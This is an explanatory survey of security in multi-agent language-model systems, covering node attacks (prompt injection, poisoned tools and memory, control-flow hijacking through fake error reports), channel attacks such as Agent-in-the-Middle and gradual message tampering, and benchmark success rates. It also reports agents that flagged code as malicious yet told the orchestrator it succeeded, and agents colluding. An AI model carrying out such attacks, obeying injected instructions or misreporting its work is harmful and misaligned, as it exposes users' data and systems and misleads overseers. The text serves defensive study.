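# Attack surfaces in multi-agent systems: compromised agents, disrupted communication and cascading failure

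## What is a multi-agent system, and where can it be attacked?

A multi-agent system is two or more agents that exchange messages to do a shared task, sometimes alongside people. An agent is a program that repeatedly plans a step, acts through a tool (such as a web search, code interpreter or file editor) and observes the result. In most recent systems, a large language model does the planning. Because the agents rely on one another's messages, an attacker who changes how one agent behaves or interferes with the messages can spoil a decision that another agent makes several steps later. An attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can influence a system. A multi-agent system has two attack surfaces, the agents and the channels between them.

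*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system that runs in the loop, so a language model that answers a prompt once does not qualify. It counts two agents as linked when one can affect what the other does or knows. The link may be a message in plain English, a structured call from one program to another, or a file that both read and write. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) adds that agents may hold private information and pursue different goals, and that they often communicate in free-form text, whereas older distributed software used rigidly defined interfaces. Free-form text makes it much harder to specify in advance what a legitimate message looks like.

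### Why several agents instead of one

Suppose a small accounting firm wants a program that converts foreign invoices into euros. An employee gives the job to an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to other agents and combines their results. The orchestrator asks a researcher which exchange rates the tax office accepts and passes the answer to a coder, which writes the program. A reviewer runs the program on a batch of sample invoices and reports whether it passes. The orchestrator then sends the program and the reviewer's verdict to the employee, who approves or refuses the release.

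A single agent could do all of this, but the reasons for dividing the work among several predate language models. *Beyond Robustness* (Prorok, Malencia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of robot teams, lists sharing work, covering a larger area and specialising. *Security of Multi-Agent Cyber-Physical Systems* (Owoputi and Ray, 2022) adds that several agents can see different parts of their surroundings and judge independently, which gives some protection when one component fails. MetaGPT and ChatDev, two frameworks for building teams of language-model agents, likewise assign separate agents to separate stages of software development. A later agent in such a team may correct an earlier agent's error, but it may also accept or amplify it, as *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* (2026) points out.

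How much a team loses when one member fails depends on how its members rely on each other. Prorok and colleagues use "collaboration" only for teams whose members have different capabilities. Performance in these teams is a step function, because the result is satisfactory only when every capability is present. The invoice team is collaborative in this sense. A second researcher might speed it up a little, but extra researchers can't replace a missing reviewer.

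Dividing work among agents can also make an attack harder. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) tested two existing attacks on single agents operating a desktop computer and on Magentic-One, a multi-agent system. The attacks reached their goal in 37 to 77 percent of attempts on the single agents, depending on the attack and the model, and in none of the attempts on Magentic-One with the same three models. The two set-ups differ in more than the number of agents, so this result is weak evidence that multi-agent systems are safer in general, and the paper's own subject is an attack designed to pass from agent to agent.

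Teams like this were still uncommon in business in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that organisations run many agents but rarely connect them on purpose. The main exception is coding tools that start worker agents under an orchestrator, an arrangement similar to the invoice team's. Otherwise, agents working for different employees may interact by accident in a shared document, calendar or codebase.

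### The team as a graph

Engineers who study networked agents usually draw the system as a graph, with the participants as nodes and the channels between them as edges. The graph for the invoice team looks like this.

```
researcher        coder
          \      /
        orchestrator ---- human
              |
           reviewer
```

Each link in the drawing represents two one-way channels, because an attacker may tamper with the coder's messages to the orchestrator but not with the replies. The drawing therefore has five nodes, four links and eight one-way channels.

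A system's topology is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. The example above is a star, and the orchestrator is its hub, the agent through which most messages pass. The same five participants could form a chain, with messages passing from the orchestrator to the researcher, the coder, the reviewer and the human in turn. In a tree, the orchestrator might direct the researcher and the coder, while the coder directs the reviewer. In a full mesh, every participant can message every other. According to *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, the MetaGPT framework uses a chain by default, while AutoGen uses a tree and CAMEL uses a star. Some newer systems choose the pattern separately for each task.

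A chain, a star or a tree joins $n$ participants with $n-1$ links, the fewest possible, so cutting any one link splits the group. A full mesh has $n(n-1)/2$ links, which is ten for the invoice team, and an attacker would have to cut four of them to isolate one participant. However, the extra links also let a compromised agent write directly to everyone.

### Attacks on nodes and attacks on edges

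An attack on a node changes how an agent behaves. The compromised agent keeps its place in the team and its permissions, but works wholly or partly for the attacker. In an attack on an edge, or channel attack, the attacker reads, alters, forges, delays or drops messages in transit without changing the agents themselves.

Suppose the tax office accepts only the central bank's daily rate, but the coder receives a message giving a different rate. The researcher may have written the wrong rate, or someone may have changed a correct message in transit. The coder may not be able to tell which happened from the text alone.

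An attacker can use either surface to make the system produce wrong output, produce no output or leak information. These attacks violate what security engineers call integrity, availability and confidentiality, respectively.

| Attacker's goal | Through a node | Through an edge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | A compromised reviewer passes a faulty program | The attacker changes the reviewer's "fail" to "pass" in transit |
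| No output | The reviewer never sends a verdict | The attacker drops the verdict |
| Leaked information | A compromised coder sends the sample invoices to an outsider | The attacker reads the invoices on their way to the coder |

The attacks in the two columns have different requirements. An attacker who controls the coder can do whatever the coder has permission to do, such as running code. An attacker on the channel needs access to the path that messages take, and depends on a recipient to act on the altered message. *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS* (2025) notes that interception becomes possible when agents run on different servers. Blocking messages requires the least understanding of the target. *Randomized Transmission Protocols for Protection against Jamming Attacks in Multi-Agent Consensus* (2018) describes denial of service, the flooding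 or jamming of a network so that messages fail to get through, as an option for attackers who know little about the system.

Some attacks are hard to assign to one column. A file that two agents share is a channel under Reid and colleagues' definition of a link, so tampering with it is an attack on an edge even though no message is being sent. A web page with hidden instructions that the researcher reads and follows (a prompt injection) comes from outside the graph, but it changes the researcher's behaviour, so it is an attack on a node. If an attacker alters a message to include such instructions, the attack begins on an edge and ends with a compromised node. It seems most useful to classify this last case by its point of entry, as an attack on an edge, because an intact channel would have stopped it.

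### Faults, and what agreement requires

Distributed computing, the study of how separate computers work together, classifies failures by what a component does, whatever the cause. If five friends are choosing a restaurant by text message and one stops replying, the failure is the same kind whether her phone died or someone stole it.

- A *crash* fault means that a participant stops and does not resume. One friend's phone dies for the night.
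- An *omission* fault means that some messages never get sent or received. One friend has poor reception, and every third text vanishes.
- A *Byzantine* fault allows any behaviour at all. One friend tells two of the others that everybody wants Thai food, and tells the remaining two that everybody wants pizza.

*Failure modes in distributed systems* (Videla, 2013) describes these failures as nested classes. Byzantine failures include omissions, and omissions include crashes, so a design that survives Byzantine faults also survives the milder ones, but the reverse isn't true. The mildest is the fail-stop failure, in which the other components know that one has stopped. An example is the friend who texts "count me out" before the battery dies. This makes a large practical difference compared with a friend who simply goes quiet, because the rest of the group can get on with choosing.

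The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals around an enemy city who must agree on one battle plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors. The paper shows that with unsigned messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total. The traitors stand for malfunctioning computer parts that give conflicting information to different parts of a system, so a Byzantine fault need not be malicious.

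These fault classes describe senders, but an attack on an edge can produce the same symptoms. If the researcher's findings never reach the coder, the researcher may have crashed, or someone may have dropped the message. If someone alters the findings in transit, the researcher appears to have sent false ones. A fault class therefore describes what the other agents have to cope with, but gives little indication of where the attacker got in.

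The group is trying to preserve three properties. *Consensus* means that all the honest participants agree on one value, answer or plan, as when the honest friends all turn up at the same restaurant. *Validity* means that the choice is legitimate, for example because an honest participant proposed it. A restaurant that closed last year, suggested by the liar, would not be a valid choice. *Liveness* means that the group eventually decides instead of texting indefinitely.

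A group can have consensus without validity. Take four networked thermometers that repeatedly replace their readings with the average of all four. Three are honest and start at 19, 20 and 21 degrees. The fourth reports 40 in every round and never updates. After one round the honest three all read 25, and from then on their shared reading $x$ follows

$$x_{k+1} = \frac{3x_k + 40}{4},$$

which takes them to 28.75, then to about 31.6, and after ten rounds to nearly 39. They agree perfectly, and on a temperature that none of them measured. Stable agreement on something wrong is a false consensus. Liao, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks*, state the general point: a single adversary can pull every other agent to an arbitrary value just by holding its own value constant.

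Validity is easy to define for numbers, since the agreed temperature should lie between the lowest and highest honest starting values, or within some small margin of that range. Written answers, such as two accounts of the tax rules, have no range or midpoint, so for language-model teams validity has to mean either that an honest agent proposed the answer or that the answer passes some outside check.

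### The same distinction in robot teams

Control engineers were separating the two attack surfaces before language-model agents existed. *An Overview of Recent Advances of Resilient Consensus for Multiagent Systems* (Aslam, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) divides cyberattacks into those on an agent and those on the communication medium, and notes that both break up the communication graph. *Resilient Consensus Control for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) calls them point attacks and edge attacks, and describes an agent under point attack as "moved out" of the topology. That description fits an agent that stops communicating, but it fits a compromised agent poorly, because such an agent is dangerous when it stays in the topology and its neighbours keep listening to it.

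Liao and colleagues' definitions handle that case better. A normal agent follows the agreed update rule and sends its true value to all its neighbours. A malicious agent, as they define the term, breaks the rule but still sends every neighbour the same value, like the stuck thermometer. A Byzantine agent may break the rule and also send different values to different neighbours. The narrower malicious class fits broadcast networks, such as wireless sensors, where all neighbours hear the same transmission. Agents that message each other privately can send conflicting values, and the coder and the reviewer in the invoice team would have no direct way to compare what the orchestrator told each of them.

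Owoputi and Ray's taxonomy sorts attacks by what they do into disclosure, mutation, denial of service and impersonation. The first three correspond to leaked information, wrong output and no output, while impersonation is more of a means to any of them. An attacker gets in either through a compromised agent or from a position in the middle of a channel, and the survey has an example of each. Mustafa and Modares showed mathematically that one compromised agent can harm every intact agent reachable from it. In experiments on a group of robots holding a formation, Yang and colleagues found that interfering with the messages alone readily broke up the formation, in some cases with irreparable losses.

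An attack on an edge can use up a system's tolerance for bad nodes. *Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus and Distributed Optimization* (Chen, Wen and Li, 2025) studies both kinds of attack on one graph. Its agents can withstand up to $F$ adversaries if each agent hears from enough neighbours. But if an agent reads a blocked channel as a zero, that zero acts like another false report, and a few blocked channels can push the total past $F$. The paper instead has the agent reuse the last value it received, which works as long as the blocking does not last too long.

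Research on language-model agents keeps the older distinction between attacks on communication and malicious agents, which are listed separately in the literature table of *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026). *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) points out that tampering in older systems targeted the integrity of a protocol, whereas tampering between language-model agents targets the meaning of messages and can make a malicious instruction look like an ordinary task. Identification is also weaker, because agents often recognise each other by conversational context and role descriptions, without cryptographic proof.

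Research has also focused more on attacks on agents' inputs than on attacks on communication channels. Of the 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 that Hossain and colleagues reviewed, 56 dealt with inputs, through prompt injection and similar attacks, and only 24 dealt with the traffic between agents, memory stores and outside services. The review attributes the imbalance largely to convenience, since researchers need only access to a model to test an attack on inputs but need a working multi-agent system to test an attack on a channel.

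## How can an attacker turn an agent against its own team?

A language model receives its standing instructions, the user's request, web pages, tool results and messages from other agents as one long text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts to obey. An attacker who gets words into that text may be able to change what the agent does without altering the model or breaking into the computer it runs on. In a team, the agent that reads the attacker's words doesn't need to be able to do the damage itself, because it may pass them to an agent that can.

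### Routes into one agent

Attackers most often use prompt injection, planting instructions in the web pages, emails and documents that an agent reads. These instructions are hard to filter out when following written instructions is the agent's job. In *You Told Me to Do It* (2026), agents built on models from four families followed instructions planted in the documentation of software projects. Developers design coding agents to follow such documentation, and they would be much less useful if they ignored it.

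An attacker may instead change the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that set its role and rules. This requires more access, such as the ability to edit the team's configuration. Researchers often compromise agents this way in experiments because it works reliably.

An attacker can also manipulate an agent through its tools. Each tool has a name and a description, which the agent reads when deciding what to use. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes malicious tool servers that hide instructions in these descriptions and that an agent can't distinguish from legitimate servers. In a demonstration from *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, by the security company Trail of Bits, a web-browsing agent used a malicious tool unprompted because the tool's name suggested that it made search results safe to read.

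Finally, many agents store notes between sessions. A document that an agent reads today can alter those notes and affect an unrelated task weeks later, and Chu points out that nothing need look unusual at either moment. MINJA, an attack in Chu's survey, planted false memories with a 98.2 percent success rate using only ordinary queries. In a Trail of Bits demonstration, one web page stored a false user preference in an agent's memory. The preference took effect only when the agent visited a different page, by which time removing the first page would not have helped.

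### From an outside document to another agent's action

A compromised agent working alone can do only what its own permissions allow, but in a team, other agents act on its output with their own permissions.

Suppose someone publishes a page about euro exchange rates with a hidden instruction to send any available invoices to an outside address. The instruction could pass through the invoice team as follows.

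1. The researcher opens the page while looking for the rates that the tax office accepts. It can search the web and do nothing else, so it couldn't send an invoice anywhere if it tried.
2. The researcher's report to the orchestrator repeats the instruction as if it were one of the tax office's requirements.
3. The orchestrator copies the report into the coder's assignment.
4. The coder, which can run code and open the sample invoices, carries out the whole assignment, including the part that the attacker wrote.

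The attacker never contacted the coder, and the researcher had no access to the invoices. Security engineers would call the coder a *confused deputy*, meaning a program that uses its own legitimate permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports a very similar attack on a team whose agents were each protected by a strong defense called CaMeL. CaMeL splits an agent into two models. One reads the trusted request and writes a fixed program of tool calls without seeing any outside data. The other reads the data but can't call tools. An instruction hidden in the data therefore can't add a step to the program.

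The team consisted of an orchestrator, an agent that queried a database of job applicants and an agent that sent messages, all running GPT-5.2. The user asked the team to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The database agent and the orchestrator kept to their programs despite an instruction planted in the database. But the orchestrator pasted the summary, which still contained the instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the entire request as coming from its user, wrote a program with an extra step and e-mailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

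Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that the weakness is general. Their main assumption is that a user can ask an agent to feed one tool's output into another tool or agent. If so, in any hierarchy of two or more agents where some tool returns untrusted data, at least one request will cause that data to reach an agent as an instruction. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens, but it was rare in their benchmark. Across five models, with 949 attacked tasks each, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9 percent of the time against unprotected teams and 0.2 percent of the time when every agent had CaMeL. All the attacks that succeeded against CaMeL crossed from one agent to another in the way described above.

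### Do agents obey each other too readily?

The coder in the example could still have refused. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether 18 models would refuse to install malicious software on a test machine. The model versions dated from November 2024 to July 2025 and included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Seventeen models installed the software when a user asked directly, 15 when the request was hidden in a document that the agent retrieved, and all 18 when another agent passed on the request. Five models noted that the direct request was malicious but carried it out anyway.

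The perfect score in the last condition is weaker evidence of misplaced trust than it looks. Lupinacci and colleagues count a model as vulnerable if it ran the software at least once in up to 18 runs, so their headline figures don't show how often a peer's request worked. Fifteen of the models failed all three tests, so the differences between conditions come entirely from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. The agent that received the peer's request also had only one job, to execute whatever the calling agent sent, so its compliance may reflect that role more than any special trust in other agents.

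No one appears to have repeated this experiment on newer models, but related studies from 2026 have mixed results. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) had one agent make unsafe requests to another and found that agents complied more often when the requester had the higher status. This suggests that an agent taking orders from an orchestrator may be especially prone to obeying unsafe ones.

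On the other hand, Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, found that several recent models almost entirely disregard unsupported claims by other agents. They tried to mislead 18 models about facts in short fictional stories, using either a forged document or an unsupported claim by another agent. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol never accepted the agent's claim but always accepted the forged document. Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and smaller model, accepted the agent's claim in 51 percent of cases and the document in only 8 percent.

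How a message arrives also matters. Wang and Mannby tested a false report with identical wording, and models adopted it in 102 of 120 trials when it arrived as the result of a task they had delegated, but in 18 of 39 when it arrived as a message from a peer. The newer models seem to resist other agents' opinions but accept much more readily anything that looks like evidence or like work they asked for.

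Compliance is also hard to measure. *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (2026) used a language model to judge whether agents had complied with harmful requests, and the resulting compliance rates were 13 to 28 percentage points higher than those from alternative judges. Lupinacci and colleagues avoided the problem by checking whether the software ran.

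### Corrupting the work

A compromised agent can corrupt the team's output or its coordination, which covers who gets each task and which agent runs next. If the researcher reports the wrong exchange rate, the program comes out wrong even though every agent did its usual job. If the researcher says that the reviewer is unavailable and the coder should test its own program, the program goes unreviewed, even if the exchange rate is correct. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes injected messages, which change what counts as an instruction, from hijacked control flow, which changes which component may act.

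An attacker can corrupt an agent's output without giving it any instructions. Wang and Mannby put forged records into a store of files and asked two commercial coding products, Claude Code and Codex, to answer 180 questions from it. Each forgery had two flaws that a careful reader could spot. In one test the forgery was a note supposedly written by a senior archivist, and in another a set of five documents that supported one another.

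| Product and forgery | Orchestrator reads the files itself | A weaker sub-agent reads them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 of 180 wrong | 20 of 180 wrong |
| Claude Code, five documents | 1 of 180 wrong | 75 of 180 wrong |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 of 180 wrong | 44 of 180 wrong |

The errors almost disappeared when the sub-agent was the same model as the orchestrator, with none in either Claude Code test and one in Codex, so delegation alone did not cause them. In the five-document test, the weaker sub-agent's summary mentioned the forgery's missing provenance in only 96 of 180 cases, so the orchestrator often had no reason to be suspicious. But the orchestrator also accepted the false answer in 21 of the 96 cases where the summary did mention the missing provenance.

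A strong orchestrator can miss a forgery even when it reads the files itself. Without any delegation, Codex accepted a different forgery, a notice claiming to correct an earlier record, in 172 of 180 cases. Delegating to a weaker sub-agent makes this failure much more likely only when the stronger model would have noticed the forgery.

### Corrupting the coordination

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) was the first paper to describe attacks on coordination in language-model teams as a distinct class, which it calls control-flow hijacking. It distinguishes the data that agents produce from the metadata that the system uses to organise itself, such as status reports, error messages and progress updates. The attacker falsifies the metadata, which an orchestrator reads to decide what should happen next.

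In the basic version, a user asks the team to open a file or web page that an attacker has prepared. The content looks like an error report, and the reading agent relays it accurately. The orchestrator's job includes working around errors, so it sends the file to an agent that can run code. Both agents are responding as they would to a real error, to help the user.

Triedman and colleagues tested this on three frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with four models from OpenAI and Google that are now old (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini 1.5). The harmful code would have given an attacker remote control of the user's computer. In the main test, the attack's success rate as averaged in the paper was 45 to 64 percent, depending on the framework and orchestrator. A plain average of the paper's per-model figures is higher, at roughly 49 to 77 percent. Older prompt injections almost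 never worked on the same systems.

The difference between a model's behaviour alone and in a team was clearest for GPT-4o. It never ran the harmful code when a user asked for it directly, but teams built on it ran the code in 58 to 90 percent of hijacking attempts. The hijacking attack succeeded 58 percent of the time against Magentic-One, which had withstood every single-agent attack in the comparison described earlier. Its earlier success therefore seems to reflect the choice of attacks more than any general strength of multi-agent design.

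Refusals by individual agents did not reliably stop the attack either. In one run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some itself, added a warning not to execute it, and the code-running agent executed it. In several other runs, the coding agent recognised that the code was malicious and put warnings in it, but reported success to the orchestrator without passing on the warnings, and the orchestrator ordered the code to run.

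Trail of Bits reproduced the attack in Google's Agent Development Kit and built several variations. In one, the code-running agent can publish web pages that the browsing agent later reads, so one hijack can produce the input for the next. In another, a security check inspects material from the web but ignores a link that the user pasted in, and the attack enters through that link. The demonstrations don't include success rates, so they show that the attacks are possible but not how often they would work. Most of them exploit the same weakness, in which an agent with extensive permissions acts on unchecked output from an agent with few.

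An attacker can also interfere with coordination by giving the orchestrator false information about the other agents. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrustFork, a benchmark of 1,890 tasks in which an orchestrator chooses among four sub-agents, one of which has a harmful goal. In some tasks, the orchestrator sees a label for each sub-agent stating whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family. Orchestrators obtained the harmful sub-agent's response in 25.9 percent of tasks when the labels were true and 74.6 percent when they were reversed. In the paper's worked examples, the models behind the labels also change, so the labels may not account for the entire increase.

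Even when another sub-agent contradicted the harmful advice, the orchestrator adopted it or let the sub-agent that gave it act in 72 percent of cases, averaged over 16 combinations of orchestrator and supporting software. GPT-5.6-Sol did so in 48.6 percent of cases in one of its two set-ups. These percentages cover only cases with a contradiction, which were uncommon. When orchestrators could consult as few sub-agents as they liked, 73.2 percent of tasks produced no evidence against any response.

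### Comparing the types of attack

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) offers the broadest comparison, with 300 adversarial cases, 50 for each of six attack types, along with 211 simulated tools and 100 harmless tasks. Teams of four agents work in education, law, finance, healthcare or news. The main results cover ten models, from GPT-4 to Llama 3.1 8B, in three configurations: an orchestrator, a fixed rotation, and a team in which each agent picks the next one. Averaging the published figures over the ten models gives these attack success rates, in percent.

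| Attack | Orchestrator | Fixed rotation | Agents pick the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction added to the user's request | 82 | 79 | 68 |
| User's request falsely attributed to an authority | 78 | 80 | 82 |
| Harmful instruction in tool output or other outside content | 27 | 56 | 52 |
| One agent that produces wrong or nonsensical output | 44 | 47 | 47 |
| Two agents that contradict each other | 10 | 23 | 14 |
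| Agents that collude | 4 | 13 | 3 |

The two most successful attacks require the attacker to alter the user's own request, which is much harder than planting a document. The configuration made a large difference for planted instructions, where the orchestrator roughly halved the success rate. The row for wrong or nonsensical output covers what Kavathekar and colleagues call a Byzantine agent. The term is broader in distributed computing, where such an agent may also lie consistently and plausibly.

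Under the orchestrator, no run with colluding agents ended in a refusal, and the evaluation counted every unsuccessful run as a failed attempt. The low figures for collusion therefore don't show that the teams resisted it. Often one colluding agent completed its part and the other failed, so more competent models might well collude more successfully.

The ranking in the table also doesn't seem stable. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) attacked a six-agent system and succeeded 19 percent of the time with direct injection, compared with 31 percent for injection through messages between agents and 28 percent for attacks that manipulated the orchestrator. The paper attributes the low figure for direct injection partly to better system prompts. TAMAS compares teams only with other teams, so it can't show whether dividing the work among agents made any of the attacks easier.

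### Do newer models resist better?

The best recent models resist planted instructions much better than the ones in the 2025 studies. The most direct comparison comes from Peters-Gill and colleagues, who ran the same attacks on unprotected teams built from different models. Attacks succeeded 36.1 percent of the time with GPT-4.1 and 24.6 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5 percent with Claude Fable 5 and never with GPT-5.5.

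Low rates can have other causes, however. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also had a rate of 2.1 percent, but it completed only 28 percent of the harmless tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test.

Tests on single agents show a similar improvement. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), none of 140 multi-step attacks on browser agents succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But benchmarks like these use a fixed set of attacks, whereas real attackers can keep trying new ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent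 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even a 0.5 percent success rate would matter to a company whose agents read thousands of outside documents a day.

More capable models were only slightly more robust in the competition, and newer models are not always more robust. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) tested models on the same benchmark with an automated attacker that had ten attempts at each task. The attacker succeeded on 3.3 percent of tasks against Claude Opus 4.5 and on 93.3 percent against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer model. Robustness seems to depend more on how a developer trains a model than on how new the model is.

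Recent models have also improved most at resisting instructions that look like attacks. In the legal tests of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 resisted most openly harmful instructions, but it resisted much less often when the same kind of instruction looked like an ordinary step in the work. Wang and Mannby found the same pattern in late 2026 with Claude Code and Codex, where explicit instructions failed but forged records often succeeded. An attacker would therefore probably have more success against a team of recent models by supplying false information than by giving instructions.

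## How can an attacker do damage by touching only the messages?

If an attacker changes the researcher agent's report on its way to the coder agent, the coder writes a faulty program based on what looks like a genuine report. The attack leaves every agent's instructions, tools and memory unchanged, so an inspection of the agents would find nothing wrong.

### Reading, altering and forging

To read messages, an attacker needs access to a place where they pass or are stored, such as the network between two servers, a relay service, a log or shared memory. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on multi-agent security, distinguishes attackers who control shared infrastructure, such as the router or the shared data store, from those who control an agent, a user account or outside content. Infrastructure is the most useful position for reading because it carries or stores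 many agents' messages.

To alter a message, an attacker has to block the original and send a changed version in its place, so being able to copy the traffic is not enough. An attacker who can do this can also drop, delay or replay messages.

Forging a sender's identity may require the least access, since the attacker only has to get a message delivered under a trusted name. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes attackers who make content seem to come from a trusted agent by manipulating metadata fields that communication protocols treat as authoritative. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes attackers who give an agent or resource nearly the same name as a genuine one, which can mislead an orchestrator looking for help.

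There is little direct evidence on how often forged messages work. Kavathekar and colleagues tested an impersonation attack, but it put a false claim of authority in the user's own request rather than forging a message between agents. Wang and Mannby's comparison of delegated results with peer messages is more relevant, and it suggests that a forged reply to a delegated task is more dangerous than a forged message from a peer.

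### Why an altered sentence looks normal

Computers routinely detect damaged data with a checksum, a short number that the sender calculates from the message and the receiver recalculates. Suppose the researcher sends the exchange rate 1.08 along with the sum of its digits, 9. If noise on the line turns the 8 into a 3, the digits add up to 4 instead of 9, so the receiver rejects the message. But an attacker who changes 1.08 to 1.03 can also change the checksum to 4, and the receiver will accept the message.

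Real checks are much more elaborate, but Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026) point out in *MIRROR* that if a check doesn't use a secret, whoever changes the message can recalculate the number. Message signing uses a secret and would expose the change, but Hossain and colleagues note that language-model agents typically don't sign their messages to each other.

Without a signature, the recipient can judge a message only by its content. Older software often had some protection, because a program that expects a rate between 0.5 and 2 can refuse 108. A sentence can't be checked against a range in this way. "The tax office accepts the central bank's daily rate" and "The tax office accepts the central bank's monthly average rate" are both grammatical, relevant and typical of what a researcher might write. The coder could catch the change by looking up the rule, but it had delegated that lookup to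 the researcher.

Agents also reword each other's messages constantly, so a difference in wording between the researcher's report and the coder's assignment isn't suspicious in itself. Yang and colleagues warn that a sequence of exchanges can become unsafe even when each exchange is valid, because a summary or translation has dropped the origin or purpose of information that a later agent needed.

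### Agent-in-the-Middle

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, February 2025) gave an early demonstration of a channel attack on language-model teams, called Agent-in-the-Middle. The attacker intercepts only the messages sent to one victim agent, and knows the team's task but not which models the agents use or how they are connected. The attacker uses a language model to read the intercepted messages, send the victim instructions that serve the attacker's goal, and revise those instructions as the conversation continues. This makes the attack similar to a prompt injection delivered through the channel.

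He and colleagues tested teams of three to six GPT-4o agents in the AutoGen and CAMEL frameworks. The teams were arranged as a chain, tree, full mesh or random graph. They answered multiple-choice questions in biology and physics and solved two sets of programming problems. The attacker wanted the team either to refuse the task or to produce a particular output. For the science questions, this output was a specific wrong answer, and for the programming problems it was an extra function that scanned the user's file names.

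This makes 64 combinations of framework, topology, task set and goal. The attack succeeded more than 40 percent of the time in all 64 and more than 70 percent of the time in 50 of them. Averaging the published figures gives these success rates, in percent.

| Attacker's goal | Science questions | Programming problems |
|---|---|---|
| A particular output | 61 | 90 |
| Refusal | 91 | 81 |

Attackers could induce a refusal much more easily than a chosen wrong answer. He and colleagues attribute this to refusing being a simpler operation, whereas other agents can notice and challenge a changed answer. An agent that knows some biology can work out that an answer is wrong, but it has less basis for disputing another agent's claim that a question is too risky to discuss.

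The order is reversed for programming, probably because the program still solves the problem with the extra function in it, so the other agents have no reason to object. The result for science questions may also understate the danger. The attacker tried to move the correct letter four places along the alphabet, so that A became E, but these questions only have options A to D. The attacker's answer was therefore never one of the choices, and a more plausible wrong answer might have succeeded more often.

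Topology also affected how often attacks produced wrong answers, with success rates of 77 to 93 percent in chains and 41 to 73 percent in other topologies. In a chain, later agents build directly on the victim's output, with no chance to discuss it.

The main figures come from the most persuasive of three versions of the attack. In one set-up, attacks aimed at causing a wrong answer succeeded 41 percent of the time with this version and 20 percent with the least persuasive one. GPT-4o also dates from 2024. He and colleagues found that teams running stronger models resisted better, although they compared only three GPT models.

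They also attacked two ready-made software-development teams. In MetaGPT, a chain with no monitoring, the attack succeeded 76 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the victim and the task set. In ChatDev, it never worked through messages to the agents playing the chief executive and chief product officer, but it worked 45 to 69 percent of the time through messages to the chief technology officer and the programmer. ChatDev specifies the goal and expected output of each phase, and only the technology officer and the programmer take part in the coding phase. A narrow job description seems to limit what an attacker can achieve through an agent, at least when the attacker wants something outside that job.

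Lun and colleagues repeated the attack in 2026 with Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reconstructing it from the published description because no official code was available. Undefended AutoGen teams failed on every programming problem in every topology, and a MetaGPT team running Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 90 to 100 percent of them. CAMEL teams did much better, with average success rates of 27 to 37 percent on programming. On science questions, their rate ranged from 1.4 to 89.8 percent depending on the topology.

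The reconstruction may explain some of the differences from the original results, and Lun and colleagues treat the absolute figures as only indicative. But the attack clearly still works on GPT-4o. It is less clear whether it works on the strongest models of late 2026, because Agent-in-the-Middle relies on planted instructions, which those models resist much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro does.

### Small changes over several rounds

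An attacker can also change what the messages say without inserting instructions. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, August 2025) introduced MAST, which makes a series of small changes to messages as a team of agents talks. A single small change rarely has much effect and a large one is easy to notice, so MAST works toward its goal over several rounds and leaves some messages alone. Each altered message has to stay close to the original in meaning and style. The attacker controls some of the channels and can watch the team for a long time, but can't change the agents.

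The experiments covered six sets of tasks in three topologies, with Llama 3.1 70B running the agents. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's goal showed up in the team's final output. A second copy of the same model measured stealth by checking whether each message fitted its sender, fitted the task and contained nothing malicious or odd. A higher stealth score means that the second copy flagged less.

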